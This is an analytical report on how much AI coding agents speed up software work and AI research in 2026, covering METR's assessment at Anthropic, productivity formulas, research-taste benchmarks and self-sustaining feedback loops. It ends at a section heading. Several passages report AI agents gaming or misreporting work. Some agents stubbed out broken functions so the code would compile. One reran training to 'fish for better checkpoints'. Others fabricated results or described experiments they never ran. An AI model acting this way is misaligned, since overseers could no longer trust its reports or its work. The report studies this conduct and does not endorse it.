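| Self-reported speed | Too high | People misjudge their time and include jobs they would have skipped |
| Delivered products | Too low for a programmer's own speed | Review, testing and launch hold products back, and a better release still counts once |

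The 2025 trial shows how misleading lines of code can be as a measure of productivity. When programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour of work they had forecast, but took 19% longer. They therefore wrote roughly a quarter more lines per hour worked while finishing tasks more slowly. Line counts still carry some information, which Kwa (2026) tries to use in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, but he has to assume that each line is as good and as concise as before.

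Product releases are the measure closest to what customers care about, but they are also the slowest to reflect gains from AI tools, because a company may take months to release finished code. The true gain in useful programming work probably lies between the eightfold rise in lines of code and the 30% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found, much nearer the lower figure.

### Two very large rewrites

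The biggest gains on record come from translating an existing program into another programming language. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Sumner, wanted to move it from the Zig language to Rust, which rules out many kinds of memory error before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May, with about 64 copies working at once at the peak. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, so the port took about a hundredth of the engineer time.

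He is not neutral, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model. The 11 days also leave out later work, including 11 rounds of security review and fixes for 19 things the port was known to have broken. But the port works. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun.

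GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot agent, moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the project took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, one engineer drove most of the work with a team's support, though headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. In GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents."

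Jobs like these suit AI unusually well. The old program already defines exactly what the new one must do, so nobody has to decide what to build. Bun's tests make more than a million checks and are written in a third language, so they worked on the new version unchanged. Many agents could also translate the code's 1,448 files at the same time. When some copies of Claude got the code to compile by replacing broken functions with empty ones, Sumner could notice this and tell the reviewing agents to reject it.

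Ordinary software work has few of these advantages. For instance, passing the tests is often not enough. METR's *Notes* report that, in one check of AI-written changes that had passed a standard coding benchmark, project maintainers would have rejected about half. Dubach makes a related criticism of GitHub's own 2022 experiment, in which programmers with Copilot built a simple web server 55% faster. That task also suited AI, and the experiment did not assess the quality of the result.

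Sumner adds that without AI, his team would never have spent a year on the port and would have kept fixing memory errors one at a time. Like the dashboard, but on a larger scale, the port was valuable work that did not justify three years of engineers' time, so a hundredfold saving in time overstates what Bun gained.

### A range for late 2026

A reasonable estimate is that programmers outside the AI companies who use agents on most working days do 1.3 to 2 times as much useful work as they would without AI. The lower end is a little above Microsoft's 24% because that figure leaves out the help engineers already had from older tools, and because every study here ended by May, before the summer and autumn models came out. The upper end matches the highest of the survey's median answers on value and the raw doubling at He and colleagues' company, both of which probably overstate the gain. Gains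 may be much smaller on old, complicated systems and many times larger on work with a clear specification and thorough tests.

Whole organisations gain less, probably delivering 1.1 to 1.4 times as much software. In March 2026, Dubach estimated the gain at about 10%, mostly from 2025 data, and the 30% rise in releases is more recent. No one has run a good randomised trial of the current models, so both ranges are judgements.

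The gains are rising quickly. Respondents to METR's survey put their uplift from AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The ten programmers who took part in both METR trials took 19% longer per job with AI in the first and 18% less time in the second. Their speedup from AI therefore rose by about 45% in less than a year, though with very wide uncertainty. At He and colleagues' company, the gain grew from 1.5 times after three months of use to 2 times after nine, but the researchers could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models.

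All of this is consistent with productivity growth of 25% to 50% a year. If that growth continued and companies found a way to review the extra code, programmers who use agents heavily would be 1.6 to 3 times as productive by the end of 2027.

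## How much faster AI companies are improving their models

AI companies should gain more from coding agents than their customers do, because their engineers get the strongest models months early and can run them on far more compute than most customers would pay for. These gains don't necessarily make the next model arrive sooner. Most of the public evidence on whether they do comes from Anthropic, which published its own figures in mid-2026 and then let METR examine its internal data.

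### Anthropic's own figures

The claim that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code is conservative, because it covers only lines that reached the production codebase and that the company could trace to Claude. Some of the rest came from programs that generate files automatically, not from people. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

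Code per person at Anthropic rose to 2.5 times its 2021 to 2024 average in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic divides by everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a salesperson who tries Claude Code once lowers the average.

The company also tracks how often Claude finishes a job without anyone correcting it. On the most open-ended problems the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges these sessions, and the mix of jobs changes from month to month, so the trend is more reliable than the level. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else, and in about two hours it found the one debugging setting responsible. The same work would normally have taken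 a person two or three days.

Anthropic staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Reviewing that code has become a bottleneck, as code review did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before it merges. A test on old code showed that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

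In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the dashboards and other extra work that inflate such answers. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the wording and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

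A newer measure, the R&D Automation Index, grades each kind of AI research work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Claude reached that level on 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. About 30,000 agents were then working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

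### From lines of code to research

None of these figures gives the speed of research directly. Kwa, who works at METR, tried to derive it from the code count. He treats a researcher's output as the product of code and everything else (thinking, reading results, talking to colleagues), each weighted by the share of time it took before AI. If code output rises by a factor M, and coding used to take a share β of the time, then:

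researcher uplift = M^β

Kwa sets β to one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. With M at 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between code and other work. Nobody has measured the real value, but Kwa shows that it matters little. If code is a poor substitute for other work (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers who code faster shift their hours to other work and spend only 17% of their time on code. An eightfold rise in output then means that each hour of coding yields 23 times as much. If code is a good substitute (an elasticity of 2), they spend 83% of their time on code, and each hour has to yield only 4.8 times as much for the same rise in output. The uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

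The same reasoning rules out a strict bottleneck. Suppose every finding took one hour of coding and one hour of other work. If coding became instant, a researcher who had split an eight-hour day evenly between the two could spend all eight hours on the other work. She would produce twice as many findings and need twice as much code, so she would have no use for eight times as much.

That argument fails if much of the extra code is useless, and some of it probably is. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built things like a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. AI may also use more lines for the same job. Ten programmers in METR's 2025 trial wrote about 1.8 times as many lines on jobs where they could use AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for that, and assuming that AI speeds up careful, high-stakes code much less than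 throwaway code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. His central guess is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

AI research also needs compute, which faster researchers do not supply. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the pace of progress depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and on compute raised to the power 0.45. With compute held constant, an uplift of 2.8 then makes AI progress about 1.8 times as fast. Applying both formulas to each quarter gives:

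| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Implied researcher uplift | Implied pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The figures are too high if Claude writes more code than necessary, and too low if it also helps with reading, planning and analysis, which the calculation ignores. Kwa published his figures in July, before METR had seen any of Anthropic's data on the pace of model improvement.

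### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, spending on agents and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

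The main public result comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together, so the models need not all have taken the same tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, so its scores are not comparable with those of the public index.

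Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two. The interval covers only statistical uncertainty in the scores. METR's overall estimate, based on everything it saw, is that the pace has doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 baseline, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

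METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but steady growth in compute produces steady progress. Compute could explain an acceleration only if its growth had sped up enough, and METR had the data to check whether it had.

### Whether the scores really bent upward

Ord interprets the same scores differently because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If models normally gain ten points a year and one unusually large model adds five more, progress that year is one and a half times the old rate, but it returns to ten points the next year. Allowing for such a jump, Ord estimates the acceleration at about 1.4 times.

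The models that came after Mythos are the best check on this. Anthropic finished training three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could support the idea of a single jump at Mythos, but not once the internal models are included. The internal models are evidence against a single jump, although they cover only about four months. METR also repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave about the same answer. Rodriguez reports that an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, tried to cast doubt on the result with public data and ended up convinced by it.

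METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is the company catching up. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with its rivals' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR offers catching up as one explanation. Another is that Anthropic tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did.

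A bend of this size also occurred in April 2024, when the best score from any company on the public index began to rise 90% faster, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI connects that change with the first reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. At the time, Claude could complete tasks of about four minutes and wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code. A new training method can therefore nearly double the slope, so the bend of October 2025 isn't by itself evidence that AI was the cause.

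All of these scores come from well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani note METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Gradable tasks are also the easiest to train on, so a company could make fast progress on them and much less on work where nobody can say exactly what a good result is.

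The index can also understate progress. METR notes that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for generations. Once a model answers nearly every question on a test, further gains hardly change its score. METR includes this possibility in its own list of weaknesses, along with signs that some growth rates have recently risen again. The list appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

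### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues used depends on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Kwa had earlier calculated almost the same speed-up from lines of code. The agreement is encouraging because test scores and code counts are quite different kinds of evidence. But Kwa's result depends on guesses about how researchers spent their time and how much compute matters, and with slightly different guesses the two figures would not have matched.

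The public argument for the 80% rests partly on timing, since the acceleration began around when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts that any of them could have kept it going for a year. Researchers also said AI helped them a lot in their own areas. One told METR that promising directions had turned up because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks."

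The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the bend in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. The table above fits that account. Coding agents could have made Anthropic perhaps 1.3 times as fast at the end of 2025, which is too little to explain a doubling, and considerably faster by the summer. But if something else produced the bend, METR has to explain why that cause faded just as AI's contribution grew, and the evidence that might settle this is not public.

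Anthropic redacted more than the reasoning behind the 80%. It could remove anything from METR's full version of about 100 pages, and it took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they did. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, therefore thinks critics of the test scores are attacking the part of the case that happened to stay public. He may be right, but outsiders can't judge the rest of the case.

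METR's staff did not expect this result. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely because discoveries get harder and progress depends heavily on compute. When sceptics change their minds after seeing private data, outsiders have some reason to think the data are strong. METR's staff still disagreed among themselves, and METR says that its researchers and Anthropic's are both very unsure how to reconcile the evidence.

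People still run the research. Staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute would hold Anthropic back in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. A doubled pace also doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself.

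### Twelvefold people in a twofold company

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff could honestly report a 12-fold gain even if the company as a whole is moving only twice as fast.

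The 12 came from interviews and from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. A few enthusiasts can raise an average like this substantially. If nine people say five and one says 75, the average is 12. The answers are probably also too high for the same reasons as those in METR's survey of technical workers.

The polls and the test scores also cover different periods. The people who answered 12 were describing the newest model, which Anthropic had just trained. The scores of a model that finished training in September reflect research done over many earlier months with weaker tools. If the latest gains are real, they should appear mostly in future models.

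Even a real twelvefold gain would shrink on its way through the company. Using Greenblatt's formula, with compute held constant, the result depends on how much of the work the gain applies to:

| Where the twelvefold gain applies | Researcher uplift | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| All of a researcher's work | 12 | 3.9 |
| Half of it, and extra code can partly replace other work | 3.5 | 2.0 |
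| Half of it, and the other half is a strict bottleneck | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The 3.9 in the top row is well above METR's high-end figure of 3, so 12 is almost certainly too high for the whole of a researcher's job. The middle row matches METR's estimated pace. The match is partly luck, since a different time share or weight for compute would change the result, but it shows that the two figures can differ by a factor of six without anyone lying or being deluded.

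Limited compute also explains why researchers might sincerely feel that they have sped up much more than their company has. A person who used to test one idea a week and can now write the code for ten may find that the company has only enough chips to test two or three. Anthropic describes something similar outside engineering, where its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue.

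### Anthropic's own threshold

The warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By that point, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. Its public estimates of how close it is to this threshold changed quickly over 2026.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. METR thought the staff survey cited in the report was of little use as evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people have trouble answering such questions accurately. It added that the argument overlooked how much AI research could accelerate before it was fully automated.

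When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, it said that AI's contribution was "well short of" a lasting doubling. Its August risk report put the speedup in progress at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. That is below two, but METR's uncertainty is too wide for the difference to be meaningful, and a reader of the August report could easily have assumed a larger margin. Later documents for new models gave speedups of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for a Haiku model. METR then estimated 1.9 with the internal models included.

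Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, by her reading, Anthropic had already passed the threshold. A narrower reading was still possible, because in April the company had written of a doubling caused by AI, and 80% of a doubling falls short of that.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied to METR's report the day it came out. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

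According to Rodriguez, Anthropic says in the latest filing for its stock market listing that it has now crossed its own threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications, but not what it would do about them. A company about to sell shares has some reason to advertise fast progress, but also a reason not to announce that it has reached a danger threshold it set itself. The filing is also consistent with METR's figures.

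METR should be able to check later claims more closely. In October, before the report came out, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data and the design of the models are off limits. Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can object to in public.

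### OpenAI and Google

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and the other leading companies have said much less about their pace. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward its goal of having, by March 2028, an AI researcher able to advance deep learning and alignment. That goal doesn't include an estimate of how much faster OpenAI works today. The closest figure is the 1.6-fold rise in experiments that Naam cited. If the number of experiments is a fair guide to the pace of research, OpenAI's gain is within METR's range for Anthropic, near the lower end, but the number counts trivial and important experiments equally.

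Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. A share of code is even weaker evidence of a speedup than an amount of code, because the same share could come from engineers who type as much as ever while AI doubles the total, or from engineers who let AI type half of an unchanged total. Most of Google's code also serves products such as search and email, so the company-wide share would be weak evidence about the much smaller group that trains its AI models.

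## Whether AI can choose research problems as well as carry them out

METR found that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers, who still run the research. They decide which questions get scarce chips, which results to believe and when to abandon an idea. As long as only people can do this well, a company can't run more projects than its people can direct, however fast its agents work. If AI learns to do it too, the cycle of AI improving AI can continue without them.

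Research taste includes picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and AI is much better at some of these than at others.

### Tasks with a fixed goal

Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, so a real training run would not speed up 52-fold. The comparison between models is sounder because they all get the same task.

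OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the kind of work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. People therefore still do much of the execution as well, even in programming, which is supposed to be AI's strongest area. OpenAI adds that part of the rise may come from its researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

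### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in Claude Code sessions from early 2026 when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, took a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

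These cases favor the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. A chess player who can improve on 64% of a grandmaster's blunders may still be much weaker than the grandmaster. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, and the models did better only about 20% of the time. If those two rates hold in general, a model would match a researcher overall only if researchers went wrong in about two-thirds of their decisions, which seems far too many. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence than either rate, though a version of Claude judged the results.

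*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) is a more demanding test that covers a whole series of experiments. It sets eight open-ended problems in AI research and separates judgement from coding. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the outcome, while the same coding agent does the programming for every model. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score with 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt.

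On this measure, the best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, however, have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be right if extra compute adds little to a score. If doubling the compute adds one point, for example, a model that scores one point higher matches the effect of doubling the compute, and one that scores three points higher matches the effect of using eight times as much. The faster trend matters more for forecasting because it measures how much more good judgement can get from a fixed supply of chips, but it also makes a modest improvement in the answers look dramatic.

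Agents can also do well on a whole project, provided it has a score to improve. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from the weak model's own performance to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 hours of combined work, roughly ten times the hours two people work in a week.

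The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The project is impressive evidence that AI can search for an answer, but it didn't test whether AI would have judged the problem worth studying.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Few studies have tested agents on research with no score to maximize. The best known, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), used a method called shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an agent the main question from a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

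They did this with two papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's incoming data no longer resembles its training data. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from any company. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and chips for experiments. The authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

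The agents handled the engineering. They debugged their own machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although nine of 11 colleagues whom the team surveyed in advance had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the human authors' own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and dropped them. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, it discarded six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no approach would work.

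The agents also made poor use of accurate criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Both agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. So the agents could suggest a promising direction and recognise a bad paper, but could not get from a failed idea to a better one.

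Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and had their own answers in mind, and no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days for comparison. Some of the team, including Kapoor and Narayanan, are well-known sceptics about runaway self-improvement. They acknowledge this and published most of the evidence. Their coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or stuck to their first conclusions too readily.

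A repeat on the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, had much the same result. That agent did find and use real data, but it spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days. The team planned further tests with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so outsiders may underestimate what the company's own staff can use.

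Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of newer models. It gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the paper's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. The later models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper during training but still fell short of its result. This test had a clear measure of success, so the lack of one can't explain every failure. Agents may need more than a score to aim at, such as a reliable way to tell whether the score has really improved.

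Both Fable 5 and Sol reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports worse problems in other sciences. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied research directions, and nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

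As long as AI agents report some results dishonestly, people have to check every claim before building on it, even if the agents choose their problems well. Better supervision by other agents may help. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent made up or misreported results, and the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught the error each time.

### Picking the question

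All of these tests gave the agents a question or a direction. Only a few studies have looked at whether AI can choose one, and most of those compare AI's preferences with those of human researchers.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers and 50% for guessing. The benchmark includes only pairs on which researchers felt confident, so it doesn't test harder choices, where people disagree.

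In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did far worse on the specific approaches. This is a reasonable test of whether AI shares a field's sense of what to do next, but a poor test of originality, because a brilliant idea that no researcher published in 2026 would count as a miss.

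In a third study, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two outside AI models rated the papers high on correctness and low on novelty, and mostly judged them good enough for a workshop but not a main conference. In 19 of 20 reviews, they found that the agents' study design made the main answer partly predictable. AI reviewers may also be too lenient. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the human experts rejected outright.

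OpenAI gathered the most direct evidence on the loop by asking researchers who had the ideas behind two of its latest models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on the later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

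These answers rely on memory, and researchers may give themselves too much credit or forget where a suggestion came from. But the answers changed within one generation of models, in the part of the work where good ideas matter most. One researcher told OpenAI he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

### Mathematics and the cost of a wrong guess

AI has already supplied the main ideas for some results in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, however you arrange *n* points on a plane, only slightly more than *n* pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with far more such pairs. Kucharski reports in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* that the mathematician Tim Gowers wrote he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". In September OpenAI published its model's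 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. This is the Millennium Prize problem that Patel cites in his forecast of superintelligence. Specialists had worked on both problems for decades, so AI can have ideas that the best people in a field missed.

The AI did not think of the problems, though. Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* points out that there are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any of them in a microsecond would still never reach Erdős's question by going through them one by one. Ord also measures the contribution of a question in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the conjecture already contains 199 of them, and the proof adds the last.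 Bits are a poor measure of difficulty, however, since the last bit of Erdős's problem took 80 years to find.

Ord points out that AI can practise on proofs because a computer can check them, but it can't practise asking research questions in the same way because nobody has a good way to score them. He thinks AI may still learn to ask good questions, perhaps very quickly.

Even if Patel is right that AI research depends less on great questions than mathematics does, a company still has to choose well among expensive experiments. Good judgement about which ideas to try is worth far more in AI research than in a field where checking them takes little time or computing, as it does with formal proofs. Suppose one idea in a hundred works. Where checking is easy, a thousand attempts will produce about ten successes without anyone choosing carefully. A company that can afford only 50 large experiments,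 and picks them blindly, has about a 40% chance of finding even one idea that works. If better judgement raised the odds to one in ten, it would find about five.

Experiments are also noisy. If luck typically moves a score by one point (one standard deviation), the best of 20 runs of a useless method will, on average, look almost two points better than it is. An agent that learns from such scores can learn to run more trials instead of finding better methods. TasteVal is the best evidence that AI can handle expensive tests, but its experiments are far smaller than a leading company's, and the method that closed 97% of the gap shows that success in a small experiment may not carry over to full scale.

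How much AI's weakness at choosing problems would slow the feedback loop depends on how AI progress happens. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that progress requires open-ended research and how much comes from improving a clear metric. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid gains of the second kind, such as making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that these will lead to explosive progress. However, efficiency is what grows in Eth and Davidson's model of an intelligence explosion. If people supplied a few new directions a year and agents did everything else, efficiency could rise quickly for a while even if AI remained poor at choosing problems. Gains would slow when a direction ran out of improvements, which is when the agents in the shadow evaluations most needed a person.

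## Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

AI could double the pace of AI progress without setting off an explosion. Suppose that each 1% improvement in AI helps researchers find another 0.5%, which helps them find another 0.25%, and so on. The original 1% grows to a total of 2%, so progress runs twice as fast as it would without the feedback. But because each gain is half the size of the one that caused it, the gains would shrink toward nothing if AI companies stopped adding people and chips.

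Now suppose each 1% gain leads to another 1.1%. The next gains are 1.21% and 1.33%, and progress speeds up even if the company never hires another person or buys another chip. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calls the ratio of each gain to the one before it the reproduction number, the term epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. In his basic model, more money, staff or computing power can speed up progress without changing this ratio. The ratio can pass one before anyone notices, because the first extra gains are small and look like ordinary progress.

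### The links in the loop

Economists measure each link in a loop like this by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. If adding 1% more researchers leads to 0.6% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.6. Elasticities along a chain multiply, so if 1% better algorithms make a model 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.3% to research effort, then 1% better algorithms add 0.6% to research effort.

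Cunningham and colleagues use this to write a condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. It equals λ/β in the growth equation used in forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Research effort is a single measure that combines the work of people and AI agents with the compute spent on experiments. The effect of capability on research effort is how much a better model raises it when the staff and chips stay the same. The effect of algorithms on capability is how much better algorithms improve a model trained with the same compute.

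### What the figures of 2026 give

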